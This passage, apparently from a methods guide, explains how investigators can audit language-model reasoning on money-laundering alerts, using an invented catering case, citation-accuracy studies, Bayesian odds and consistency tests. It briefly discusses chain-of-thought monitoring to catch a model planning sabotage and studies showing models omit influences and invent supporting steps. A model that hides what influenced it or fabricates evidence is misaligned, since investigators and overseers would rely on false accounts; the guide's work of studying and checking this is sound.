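Both sides agree that nobody should take a chain at face value. Barez and colleagues accept that chains are useful for communication and for monitoring models, and METR found that models often failed to mention simple clues. Much of their remaining dispute is about purpose. METR wants to catch a model that is planning something complicated, such as sabotage, which is hard to do without writing some of the plan down. Barez and colleagues are concerned with people who read a chain to learn why they got a particular answer.

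A model clearly doesn't need written working to be influenced by the sentence "we think this man is guilty", and this is the kind of influence that matters in casework. METR's detector also caught most simple clues, but it had an advantage that investigators lack, because a model that suddenly produces the answer to a problem it can't solve on its own leaves a visible jump in its working. A model that leans towards "laundering" because the investigator did can write an ordinary argument for laundering. The reassuring results therefore apply least to this kind of influence, which investigators have most reason to worry about.

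### The investigator's own suspicion

A chain of thought can be useful even if it doesn't show how the model reached its answer. If a model judges a claim fraudulent for unknown reasons, but its chain of thought cites a forged receipt that is in the file, the receipt is still evidence of fraud. The investigator can check each step against the file and rely on the steps that hold up. Whether those steps are correct doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer, just as the truth of a tip-off doesn't depend on whether the neighbour who gave it had a grudge.

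The neighbour's grudge does matter if the investigator treats the tip as independent confirmation. The same applies to a model's verdict. In the catering case, with the invented step S3 removed, the investigator could give the model all four items in the file with either a neutral or a suspicious prompt. The neutral prompt is "Here is the file on a catering firm. Should the bank escalate the case?" The suspicious prompt adds "We already think the owner is laundering money."

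Suppose the neutral form produces a chain that compares the $9,000 deposits with the festival note and the oven invoice, and recommends asking the owner for festival contracts before deciding. The suspicious form produces a chain that repeats the familiar argument from the size of the deposits and recommends escalation. Checking that chain step by step would again reveal no error. It never mentions the investigator's remark, so only comparing the two responses shows that the remark may have changed the recommendation.

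It might also have been chance, since a model can answer the same question differently on different occasions. The investigator should therefore put each form several times, in a new conversation each time. If the model recommends escalation in three of ten neutral runs and nine of ten suspicious ones, chance alone would produce so large a gap only about once in fifty such comparisons. (This is a test for one particular influence; testing a conclusion with systematic rewording takes more than two prompts.)

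A gap like that means the investigator has lost a second opinion. An investigator who thinks "I suspected laundering, and the model found it too" is counting one opinion twice, and so is a supervisor who reads the chain without seeing the prompt. The suspicion about the caterer may still be correct, and the chain that supports it may be the better argument.

A chain that included the statement "the investigator already suspects the owner" would be more faithful and would warn the supervisor. But the verdict would still depend partly on the investigator's view, so disclosure alone would not make it independent.

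If the recommendation is the same in both forms, the remark probably didn't decide it. The investigator should still compare the two chains, because the one from the suspicious version may have left out the oven invoice and still reached the same recommendation. Matching recommendations also don't rule out influences that both prompts share, such as the old case note or a "high risk" label on the alert.

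Sometimes the suspicion rests on a known fact, such as the owner's use of the same supplier in an earlier case that ended in a conviction. Investigators should then include that fact and its source in the file they give the model. This lets the fact appear in the chain as a step that others can check, which they can't do with a bare statement like "we already think the owner is laundering money."

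Asking the model afterwards whether the remark influenced it is a poor substitute for comparing the two prompts. The reply is a new rationale, and *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found that models' explanations omit influences even when these are written in their own traces. The comparison requires neither the model's explanation nor its trace, so an investigator can do it with a hosted model that shows only a summary of its reasoning, or no reasoning at all.

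## How can each step be checked against the evidence?

An invented detail looks just like a true one on the page, and an omission leaves nothing to look at. An investigator therefore needs a way of checking a chain that doesn't depend on noticing that something seems wrong. A claim-by-claim audit has six stages:

1. Split the chain into single claims.
2. Label each claim as a fact, an inference or an assumption.
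3. For each fact, find the passage in the case file that should back it.
4. Decide whether the passage entails the claim, merely fits it or contradicts it.
5. Test whether each inference follows.
6. Go through the file for items that the chain never used.

The last stage reveals omitted evidence because it is the only one that starts from the file. It is also the easiest to skip, because by then every sentence in the chain has a verdict and the job feels finished.

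### Splitting and labelling

One sentence often contains several claims. In the catering case, S1 ("Each deposit is just under the $10,000 reporting threshold") contains a claim about the size of the deposits and another about the threshold. The investigator checks the first in the bank records and the second in the reporting rules, and either could be wrong on its own.

Copying the wording exactly helps, because someone who tidies up a claim may correct it without noticing. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial requests, includes an audit in which the auditor must keep the wording of every claim, may not merge or delete any, and must include each one exactly once in the final result.

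In an audit, a fact is any claim that a document or record could confirm or refute, so "The recipient has no trading history" counts as a fact even if the model made it up. An inference is a conclusion drawn from other claims. S2 is an inference because its claim of deliberate splitting is based on the size of the deposits. An assumption is something the argument needs but has no evidence for.

Many assumptions never appear in the chain. To find them, the investigator can ask what else would have to be true for one step to lead to the next. To get from S2 to S4, one has to assume that anyone who splits deposits is hiding criminal money, but an honest owner might split them to avoid questions from the bank. In *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, CIA veteran Richards Heuer accepts assumptions but asks analysts to state them openly and check whether different ones would lead to a different conclusion.

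### Finding the passage

For each fact, the investigator notes the page or transaction that should support it and compares the two. A passage entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the passage is, and is merely consistent with the claim if both could be true. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) contains a practical rule for this check. The checker marks a claim as supported only if every detail in it, including each name, date and figure, is stated or plainly implied in the evidence. If the evidence covers only some of the claim, the checker marks it "cannot tell".

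The record of the wire (E2) is consistent with the claim in S3 that the recipient has no trading history. But it doesn't support that claim, because it would be equally consistent with the recipient having sold ovens for twenty years.

Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) audited forensic reports in this way in *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*. They gave Gemini, Llama and Qwen models data from two Android devices, and each model wrote one report per device. The researchers split the six reports into 612 claims and compared them with evidence that people had already reviewed.

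Of the 612 claims, they found 424 supported, 163 unsupported, four contradicted, and four overstated or incomplete, and they excluded the other 17. A reviewer who objected only to contradicted claims would have caught four of the 171 faulty ones.

On the first device, all three models found all 27 facts that the researchers considered reportable, so missed evidence does not explain the missing support. The researchers had ruled that nothing on the second device was reportable, but the models still made 65 claims, of which 38 were unsupported and one was contradicted. These rates may not hold for other cases, because the second device was a deliberate stress test and each model produced only one report per device. But the task is close to real investigative work, and the results suggest that an auditor will mostly be looking for missing support.

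The person who compares a claim with its cited passage should preferably not know the rest of the argument. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes an automated system in which the checker of interpretive claims receives only the claim and the cited passage, so that the earlier reasoning can't influence the result. The system also records the claims it rejects. An investigator can limit the influence of earlier reasoning in much the same way by giving a colleague a list of claims and passages without the conclusion. Someone who sees only E2 and "the recipient has no trading history" has little reason to let a suspicion about the caterer make up for missing evidence.

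### The catering chain, audited

Here is the whole audit for the catering case:

| Claim or item | Label | Passage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1, first part: each deposit was a little under $10,000 | Fact | E1 | Entailed |
| S1, second part: the reporting threshold is $10,000 | Fact | The reporting rules, outside E1–E4 | Correct |
| S2: this fits deliberate splitting | Inference | Drawn from S1 | Sound, but the deposits fit other explanations too |
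| S3: the recipient has no trading history | Fact | None; E2 records only the wire | Invented |
| Unstated: people who split deposits are hiding criminal money | Assumption | None | Doubtful, since honest owners may also avoid the threshold |
| S4: the bank should escalate the case as laundering | Inference | Drawn from S2, S3 and the assumption | Does not follow |
| E3: $80,000 invoice for ovens | Unused item | – | Omitted; matches the wire to the dollar |
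| E4: festivals pay the firm in cash | Unused item | – | Omitted; a possible honest source of the deposits |

S2 passes because it claims so little. Almost any pattern of deposits fits several explanations, and the chain becomes misleading only at S4, where the fit is treated as proof.

The audit shows that this chain gives the bank no adequate reason to call the case laundering, but it doesn't clear the caterer. The investigator still has to look up the recipient in a company register, ask the supplier about the invoice and ask the owner for the festival contracts. If the recipient turns out to have no trading history, the investigator can restore S3 and cite a source for it.

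### Can the model's own citations save the work?

Finding the passages is the slowest part, and investigators can ask the model to do it by citing a source after every claim. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links to sources reduced readers' agreement with wrong answers. But citations often fail to support the claims they follow.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on questions that required web research. For the leading models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model. Someone who checks only that a link opens a relevant page will therefore miss most of the citations that don't support their claims.

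Accuracy also fell as the models searched more. The cited page supported 78.6% of GPT-5.4's claims with a limit of two searches or other tool calls, 45.9% with a limit of ten, and 16.7% with a limit of 150. Claude Opus 4.6's figure fell less, from 80.0% to 57.9%. A long report based on hundreds of documents may therefore need more checking per claim than a short one, even though it looks better researched.

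These figures may make the models look somewhat worse than they were. Another model judged the citations and counted uncertain cases as failures. The software also applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in a passage, some of which it may not have been meant to cover. The models tested are no longer the newest, and they cited web pages rather than a fixed case file.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models 222 questions about a fixed set of medical guidelines and told them to back each claim with an exact quotation. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. For the best models, full support reached 72–78%. Most of the shortfall came from quotations that supported only part of a claim.

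When the researchers searched the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, they found full support for many more claims, bringing the total to 85.1%. So when a quotation didn't fully support a claim, the model had usually quoted too little. An investigator who finds that a quotation doesn't support a claim should read the rest of the document before concluding that the model invented the claim.

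*OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested AI agents on unsolved biomedical questions and found that 13.0% of their citations to published papers and 20.3% of their citations to registered clinical trials pointed to the wrong document. Answers with a wrong citation were about as likely as others to meet the study's standard for grounded reasoning, so correct citations are a poor guide to the quality of an argument.

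Supplying the documents does not solve the problem either. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) gave six systems a set of papers and examined their claims that one of these papers was a near match for a new research question. Independent checks rejected 26 of 38 of these claims. The sample is small, and the true rate could be anywhere from 38% to 100%, but the systems made a familiar error by treating a related source as a matching one. In casework, the equivalent would be a model citing a real invoice for kitchen equipment as proof that the caterer bought these particular ovens.

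In the phone study by Das and colleagues, Gemini gave valid citations for 168 of the 189 claims that needed one, Qwen for 145 of 189, and Llama for none of 135. An agency could run a similar count on a few closed cases before deciding how much to rely on a tool's citations. Investigators would still need to read the cited material, because even a good citation only shows them where to start.

### How weakness adds up

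Suppose every factual claim has passed. The inferences may still be weak, and a chain of individually reasonable steps can lead to an unreasonable conclusion. If the conclusion needs six steps, each is 90% likely to be right, and the steps are independent of one another, the chance that all six hold is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

So the argument is only slightly more likely to work than to fail. With ten such steps, the chance that it works falls to 35%. A reader who goes through the chain step by step will probably not notice this, because no single step looks doubtful.

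The calculation assumes that errors in the steps are independent and that the conclusion needs every step, but real chains often don't meet these conditions. If the steps are either all right or all wrong, perhaps because all six rely on the same bank statement, the chance that they all hold could be as high as 90%. If no two steps are ever wrong at the same time, it could be as low as 40%. Steps that the conclusion doesn't need should be left out of the calculation. The 53% is the probability that the argument holds up, not that its conclusion is true, since the customer may be guilty even if the argument fails.

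Independent pieces of evidence for the same point strengthen an argument because the conclusion doesn't need all of them to be right, whereas adding a necessary step can only weaken it. Suppose a phone record, a camera image and a card receipt each place a suspect in a certain town, and each has a 20% chance of being mistaken. If the mistakes are independent, all three are wrong only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

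A bank's alert, a colleague's case note and a model's summary count as one piece of evidence, not three independent ones, if they are all based on the same nine deposits. An investigator can check for this by tracing each item to its origin and asking whether a single error there would make all of them wrong.

### Which evidence separates the explanations

An inference can also fail because the evidence fits the opposite conclusion just as well. What matters is how much likelier the evidence is under one explanation than under another. The likelihood ratio measures this:

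likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the customer is laundering ÷ probability of the evidence if the customer is honest

Bayes' rule then updates the odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Before looking at this evidence, the investigator needs a prior probability based on how common laundering is among similar cases. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2025) reports that often more than 95% of the alerts from traditional rule-based systems were false, so a prior of 5% is realistic for an alert of this kind.

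The other numbers here are invented. Suppose that among people who trigger an alert, 80% of launderers and 20% of honest traders make a run of deposits just below the threshold. The pattern is four times as common among the launderers, so it raises the odds of laundering from 5:95, or 1:19, to 4:19, a probability of about 17%.

Counts make the same result easier to see. Out of 1,000 alerts, 50 concern launderers, and 40 of these show the pattern. The other 950 concern honest customers, and 190 of them show it too. So of the 230 customers whose deposits look like laundering, 40 (17%) are launderers and 190 are honest.

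The effect of the errors in the catering chain can be estimated in the same way. Suppose that a recipient without a trading history would be three times likelier under laundering, and a matching oven invoice three times likelier under honest trade:

| Evidence counted | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of laundering |
|---|---|---|
| The alert alone | – | 5% |
| The deposits | 4 | 17% |
| The deposits and S3, as in the chain | 4 × 3 = 12 | 39% |
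| The deposits and the oven invoice, as in the file | 4 × ⅓ = 1.3 | 7% |

With these figures, one invented step and one omission raise the apparent probability from 7% to 39%. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the items are independent under each explanation. If the deposits triggered the alert, the 5% already accounts for them, and multiplying by four would count them twice.

Even 7% or 17% may be enough to escalate the account for a second look, but it would be a poor reason to close the account.

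The fraud agent that Sharma tested made this kind of error when it cleared payments because they resembled known honest ones. In one case, the payment was closer to the nearest honest example (a distance of 0.014) than to the nearest fraud (0.072), so the agent's claim would have passed a factual check. But most of the payments it cleared for this reason, in disagreement with the classifier, were frauds, so the resemblance was weak evidence of honesty. The stored record shows exactly how the agent went wrong, but Sharma notes that being able to audit an error does not make it any less of an error.

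### Heuer's matrix

Investigators rarely have figures for likelihood ratios. Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), a method Heuer developed for intelligence analysts, allows a similar comparison without them. The analyst lists the possible explanations as columns and the evidence as rows, then marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. Items that fit every explanation do little to show which one is right. The most likely explanation is the one with the least evidence against it. In the full eight-step procedure, the analyst also checks how far the conclusion depends on a few critical items and lists future findings that would change it.

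For the catering case, the matrix might look like this:

| Evidence | Laundering | Honest takings, banked as they came in | Honest takings, kept below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1: nine deposits of exactly $9,000 | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| E2: wire abroad after the deposits | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| E3: oven invoice for the same amount | Somewhat inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
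| E4: festivals pay in cash | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |

The third explanation, which the model's chain never considered, has no evidence against it. S3 has no row because it isn't in the file, and E3 can't be left out because every item in the file needs a row. The matrix also shows that the wire, which sounds suspicious, doesn't help distinguish between the explanations.

Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* calls the method (ACH) "a surprisingly effective, proven process" and recommends it when analysts want to leave an audit trail. The experimental evidence is much less encouraging. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, gave 50 British intelligence analysts the same problem, after training half of them in ACH for half a day. A captured man belonged to one of four invented tribes, and the analysts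 knew each tribe's size and how common 12 attributes, such as speaking a certain language, were in each. By Bayes' rule, the most likely tribe had a probability of 46%.

| | Trained in ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Identified all 12 pieces of evidence | 92% | 68% |
| Considered how well each piece separated the tribes | 80% | 32% |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 12% | 52% |

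Both groups did only slightly better than chance (25%). The training seems to have helped analysts take in all the evidence and think about which hypotheses it could distinguish. But ACH has no step for prior probabilities, and most of the trained analysts ignored them. In the catering case, this would mean ignoring that about 95 in 100 such alerts are false.

The trained analysts also departed from the method. Just five of the 25 followed its rule of counting only the evidence against each explanation. Most also counted the evidence in favour, which is arguably more sensible, because ignoring evidence that strongly favours one explanation loses useful information. Nine of the 25 reached a final conclusion that didn't match their own matrix.

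The study used a single, tidy problem with all the numbers supplied, and the analysts had worked in the job for an average of 14 months. Still, few studies in this field test working analysts. The earlier studies that Dhami and colleagues review had as few as 24 participants and found mixed results. In one, ACH reduced confirmation bias among people without analytic experience but not among those who had it.

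None of these experiments asked people to audit a model's chain of reasoning, where the main danger is that something is missing. The matrix may help more with finding omissions than with picking the right answer, because many more of the trained analysts identified all the evidence. It makes sense to use it as a worksheet for spotting gaps, with the prior probability written at the top and no total score at the bottom.

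### A triage system that has to cite its evidence

Some developers try to build these checks into the software. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes a system that sorts money-laundering alerts into "dismiss", "monitor" and "escalate".

For each alert, the software collects a small bundle of evidence, giving each item its own identifier: policy guidance, the customer's profile, the reason for the alert, the relevant transactions and similar past cases. The language model then recommends a decision and writes a rationale, citing at least one identifier in every paragraph. It must list the evidence that supports its decision separately from evidence that is missing or counts against it. A verifier checks that the cited items exist and that the amounts, dates and order of events in the rationale match them. If the verifier finds an error, the model gets a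 specific correction and tries again.

The next checks are counterfactual, meaning they change the case and run the model again. One kind looks for the smallest plausible change that would reverse the decision, such as removing the signs of deliberate splitting. The other removes an important piece of cited evidence. If the model still relies on the missing item or keeps its argument unchanged, the citation probably did not affect its reasoning.

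The researchers compared the full system with simpler methods on synthetic data. Their main dataset has 20,000 alerts and imitates the records of Spar Nord, a real bank. In the table, precision is the share of escalated alerts that should have been escalated, and recall is the share of suspicious alerts that the method escalated.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Cited items that exist | Sentences whose cited items contain the names and figures mentioned | Appropriate response when key evidence is removed |
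|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 18% | 78% | – | – | – |
| Statistical model of each alert | 42% | 66% | – | – | – |
| Statistical model of the transaction network | 46% | 71% | – | – | – |
| Language model alone | 31% | 60% | 62% | 54% | 39% |
| Language model with retrieved evidence | 49% | 73% | 96% | 83% | 57% |
| Full system with counterfactual checks | 53% | 75% | 98% | 88% | 76% |

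The language model alone did worse than both statistical models, and more than a third of the items it cited did not exist. Most of the improvement came from giving it a fixed bundle of evidence to cite. The counterfactual checks added little accuracy but made the rationale respond much more often to the evidence it cited. The full system also made fewer numerical errors than the model alone (3% vs. 11%) and invented policy less often (2% vs. 14%).

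Even so, 47% of the alerts that the full system escalated were false alarms, and it failed to escalate a quarter of the suspicious ones. Torres and colleagues don't name the language models. No investigator used the system, so the results can't show whether its rationales would improve anyone's decisions. They recommend that banks first run such a system silently on their own past alerts.

The fifth column of the table records only whether the cited items contain the names and figures in a sentence, which is a much weaker test than whether they entail the sentence. A sentence that names the recipient of the caterer's wire, cites E2 and adds that the recipient has no trading history would count as supported even if E2 contained nothing about trading history.

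The catering case also exposes a gap in retrieval. The separate list of contrary evidence gives the model a place to mention the oven invoice, but only if the invoice is in the bundle. A supplier's invoice doesn't clearly belong to any of the five types of evidence that the software collects, so the retrieval stage might leave it out.

### What the audit costs and what gets past it

Auditing a report by hand is slow. The six phone reports that Das and colleagues examined contained about 100 claims each. At three minutes per claim, checking one report would take five hours, and the investigator might have written it faster without a model. The judgements aren't clear-cut either, and the researchers still had disagreements to settle after an independent recheck of all the labels.

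Most cases will only justify a partial audit. A good way to choose which claims to check is to remove each one in turn and ask whether the conclusion still holds. In the catering chain, removing S3 weakens the conclusion most, so S3 should be checked first. Even a partial audit should include the search for unused items, because checking claims from the chain can't replace it. If the file is too long to read, the investigator can at least go through its index and open the documents that an innocent explanation would depend on.

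That search also can't find evidence that never reached the file, such as an oven invoice that the bank never obtained. The investigator can partly make up for this by listing, for each explanation, the documents that should exist if it were true. An honest purchase of ovens should have produced an order, an invoice and a delivery note, and someone can ask the caterer for them. If they can't be found, that is also evidence, though its weight depends on how well small caterers usually keep their records.

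Finally, a claim can match its source and still be false because the source is wrong. *AgenticFinBench* therefore gives each claim two verdicts, one on whether it is grounded in the material that the AI agent collected and one on whether it is factually verified, unverified or refuted. Investigators could add a column for the second verdict to their own audits. "The firm bought ovens for $80,000" is grounded in E3, but a launderer could have forged that invoice, so the claim should be marked "unverified" until someone confirms the sale. They should call the supplier on a number from a company register, since a forger would also have chosen the number on the invoice.

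## How can a conclusion be tested when the right answer is unknown?

Besides auditing a model's written claims one by one, an investigator can test its behavior by changing the question and seeing whether the recommendation changes. Removing the remark "We already think the owner is laundering money" was a simple test of this kind. Planted-cue tests check whether the chain mentions an influence, but these tests look only at the recommendation. They also don't require knowing the right answer, so they suit ambiguous cases.

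The investigator can make five kinds of change:

- ask the same question again
- reword it
- reorder the options or the evidence
- add a plausible detail
- move to a related situation, such as another kind of cash business

The first three leave the decision as it was, so the recommendation should stay the same, but it often doesn't. In *BabelJudge* (2026), an AI model chose the better of two responses, then chose again with their order swapped. In Swahili it picked the same response only 48% of the time, about what random choice would produce. An added detail or a new situation, by contrast, may be a good reason to change the recommendation, and the change then shows the investigator what the recommendation depends on.

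Each test needs a new conversation. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a small Qwen model answered the same mathematics problems repeatedly with its earlier answers still in the conversation. After one round it was almost certain of its answers but no more accurate.

### Asking the model how sure it is

It would be much quicker to ask the model for the percentage chance that it is right. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested this with 11 models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models gave themselves an 88% chance of being right and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. When guessing a person's age at death to within a year, they gave themselves a 34% chance on average, but the real chance was under 10%.

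Newer models can do much better, but not on every task. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy at spotting AI-generated portraits, according to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026). The same model was overconfident in a test closer to casework, in which models answered questions by searching a folder of invented financial documents (Sánchez, 2026, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*). GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers with at least 90% confidence. Its confidence in those answers averaged 98%, but only about 82% of them were right. Claude Fable 5's confidence was closer to its accuracy, at about 94% compared with 89–95%. The test had only 41 questions. Its marking software also rejected some correct answers, so the true gap is probably smaller.

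To check whether a model's percentages match how often it is right on a given kind of case, an agency needs cases with known answers. It could use closed cases, but later evidence settled those, and they may be easier than the ones still open.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that a model given an ambiguous question tends to settle on one reading and answer with apparent confidence. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) tested methods of estimating a model's uncertainty and found that they work well on unambiguous questions but hardly better than chance on ambiguous ones. A model that is 95% sure about the caterer may therefore have overlooked the innocent explanation.

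### Taking a vote

Self-consistency is an older method that doesn't depend on the model's rating of its own answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) describes sampling several chains of reasoning for the same question and taking the most common final answer. The method was meant to improve accuracy, but people now also treat the level of agreement as a measure of confidence. If 14 of 20 runs end in "escalate", that is the majority answer, with 70% agreement.

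Taking the majority answer from repeated runs works when wrong answers differ from one another and right ones match. But if the model's most likely answer is wrong, more runs make the majority answer more likely to be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions and found that agreement predicted correctness only weakly, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. On the science questions, when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's runs agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time.

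Reasoning seems to make a model's mistakes more alike. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem would match rose in all ten comparisons, in one case from 30% to 49%. The models made fewer mistakes when they reasoned, so voting across repeated answers was about as useful overall. But when a reasoning model is wrong, a second run is less likely to reveal the mistake.

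### The reliance certificate

*Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) combines repetition with the other kinds of change in a "reliance certificate". The underlying idea comes from philosophy. Someone who glances at a stopped clock at the one moment when it is right has a true belief only by luck, since a minute later they would have been wrong. The philosophers Ernest Sosa and Timothy Williamson therefore require knowledge to be "safe", meaning that the belief could not easily have been false. Keith DeRose makes this a matter of degree. A person's position is stronger the further circumstances can depart from the actual ones while their belief still matches the truth.

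Alvin Plantinga uses "warrant" for the quality that, in sufficient degree, turns a true belief into knowledge. Vardi and Sedoc apply the term to recommendations, where there may be no truth to match. In their account, a recommendation has more warrant the wider the range of reasonable circumstances in which it remains supported. Nobody can observe this directly, so the certificate estimates it from a model's answers in four tiers of tests. Suppose the model has recommended a laptop over a tablet for college students:

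- **T0, repetition:** ask the identical question again, ten times in their experiments.
- **T1, the same decision put differently:** swap the options, use a close synonym, or ask which device is *worse*, in which case the answer should reverse.
- **T2, a narrower case:** ask about engineering students.
- **T3, a broader or related case:** ask about students in general, or high-school students.

The results determine the category:

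| Test results | Category | What to settle before relying on the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| The preference changes in T0 or T1 | No warrant | Whether there is any basis for it at all |
| It survives T0 and T1 but changes in T2 | Conditional warrant | Which narrower description fits the actual case |
| It survives T0–T2 but changes in T3 | Basic warrant | Whether anyone intends to apply it more widely |
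| It never changes | Strong warrant | Nothing that these tests brought up |

One change is enough to fail a tier, and success in a later tier can't make up for failure in an earlier one. Under this strict rule, a model that recommends escalation in 95% of runs would fail a ten-run T0 about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). But ten matching answers are only weak evidence, since a model that gives a different answer in a quarter of runs would still give ten matching answers about once in 18 attempts. The certificate therefore also records the number of tests and changes in each tier, and an investigator with a borderline result can run more tests.

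Self-consistency covers only T0. If a model favours whichever option comes first, asking the same question twenty times will produce the same answer each time, and only T1 will expose the problem. T2 identifies facts that would change the recommendation, which repetition cannot do.

### The catering case in four tiers

In the catering case, suppose the investigator gives a model all four items in the file and asks whether the bank should escalate the case or close the alert. The model chooses escalation. The investigator lists the variations in advance and runs them, with these invented results:

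| Tier | Variations | Runs | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | None | 10 | 0 |
| T1 | Options swapped; E1–E4 in a new order; question reworded; "Which would be the worse decision?" | 4 | 0 |
| T2 | The oven invoice is confirmed as genuine; the invoice is forged; the firm is three months old; the bank has warned the owner about the threshold before | 4 | 1 |
| T3 | A market trader, a taxi firm, a church and any small business, with similar records | 4 | 2 |

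In T2, the model's recommendation changes only when the invoice is genuine, in which case it recommends closing the alert. The recommendation to escalate therefore has conditional warrant. It depends on whether the invoice is genuine, which nobody has checked, so the investigator should confirm the sale with the supplier before doing anything else.

If the supplier confirms the sale, the investigator can no longer cite the model's recommendation as a reason to escalate, though the nine identical deposits still need an explanation. If the supplier has never heard of the caterer, the bank has a good reason to escalate that doesn't depend on the model. If nobody can establish whether the invoice is genuine, the investigator should note in the case record that the recommendation depends on it.

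The changes in T3 don't affect the category, since the recommendation already failed T2. But they are a reason for the bank not to turn this one recommendation into a rule for all cash businesses.

This T2 test adds a possible fact, whereas the triage system that Torres and colleagues built removes evidence that the model cited. Like the claim-by-claim audit, the certificate identifies the invoice. It does so without anyone having to read the reasoning chain, but only if someone thought to put the invoice on the list.

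Suppose instead that the model had recommended escalation only when that option came first. The investigator would then have no grounds for relying on the recommendation and would have to decide from the file alone. The model might not be faulty. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested models that judge whether an AI agent behaved safely, and found that 53–72% of changed verdicts involved ambiguous cases or rewordings that weren't quite equivalent. Another 18–43% couldn't be explained in either way. Vardi and Sedoc also accept that a model may reasonably give inconsistent answers when two options are closely balanced. Whether the model is faulty or the options are closely balanced, its recommendation is a poor reason to choose one option over the other.

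### How well the certificate held up

Because warrant can't be observed, Vardi and Sedoc could only check whether the categories behave as the theory predicts. They mostly used 100 short questions whose answers are hard to check, such as whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn. They tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the variations.

First, 18 people compared 24 variations with the original questions. For 23 of the 24, a majority confirmed the intended tier.

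The second check used 40 new questions in ten sets, each with one question per category. Subject experts wrote half the sets and reviewed the rest. The average category never fell as the expected category rose, and the ordering was statistically significant in five of six models. But exact matches ranged from only 30% of questions for GPT-4.1 nano to 60% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The experts had a preferred answer on 30 of the 40 questions, and every model recommendation on those questions that earned any warrant agreed with the experts. But GPT-5.6 Sol gave some warrant to at least one of the ten recommendations that should have had none.

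For the third check, 63 people answered the original 100 questions, giving about 21 answers per question. People should agree more when a recommendation has more warrant, because their answers depend less on the particular situation each has in mind. Agreement and warrant were significantly associated in six of seven models, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.59. The association weakened by at most about 12% when the researchers used people's response times to adjust for difficulty. This adjustment was needed because hard questions could have produced the association by both dividing people and making models' answers less stable.

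T1 contributed most to this result. Adding it to T0 significantly improved the prediction of human agreement in six models, and adding T2 improved it further in four. T3 made no significant difference in any model, partly because few recommendations reached that stage. An investigator with little time should therefore drop T3 first.

The certificate also revealed unstable answers that stated confidence missed. GPT-5.4 mini was 100% confident when asked whether a musician should sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, yet it changed its answer in both T0 and T1. The categories significantly improved on confidence as a predictor of human agreement in five of seven models. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model tested, was not among the five, so the advantage is less certain for the models that investigators are likely to use now.

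### Stable but wrong

A model can answer consistently and still be wrong. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 financial questions with known answers, then varied the questions in ten ways, including paraphrasing them, reordering the options and adding irrelevant details. Of the wrong answers, 60% were highly consistent across the variations, and in 78% of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer every time.

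The same data also show that instability is a useful warning of error, which makes the tests worth running. By the counts Zhang and colleagues report, answers that varied were wrong 34% of the time and highly consistent ones 6%. The 6% is low partly because these models got 91% of all the answers right. Stable answers will be wrong more often in work where a model is less accurate.

Larger models don't necessarily avoid the problem. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked for questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 repeated runs. Such errors were about as common in larger models, or slightly more common, while inconsistent errors were much rarer.

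Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model could earn strong warrant for everything. They reply that an organisation can first try a model on varied decisions and reject it if the categories hardly differ. They also found that, within each company's range, the more capable models followed the experts' ordering more closely. Such a trial would catch a model that is stubborn about everything, but not one that is stubborn only about cash businesses. The investigator could check for this by running the same tests on closed files from cash businesses that turned out to be honest. If the model firmly recommends escalating those too, its firmness about the caterer is weak evidence that the case should be escalated.

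Human agreement doesn't prove that a conclusion is true either. When 22 people were asked whether coal or solar power does more environmental harm for the same amount of energy, they split 14 to 8, although the evidence clearly points to coal. Vardi and Sedoc assume only that consensus should rise with warrant, not that consensus is truth. But people and models can share a prejudice. If both distrust businesses that deal in cash, their agreement about the caterer would make the certificate look better than it is.

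### Which variations are reasonable?

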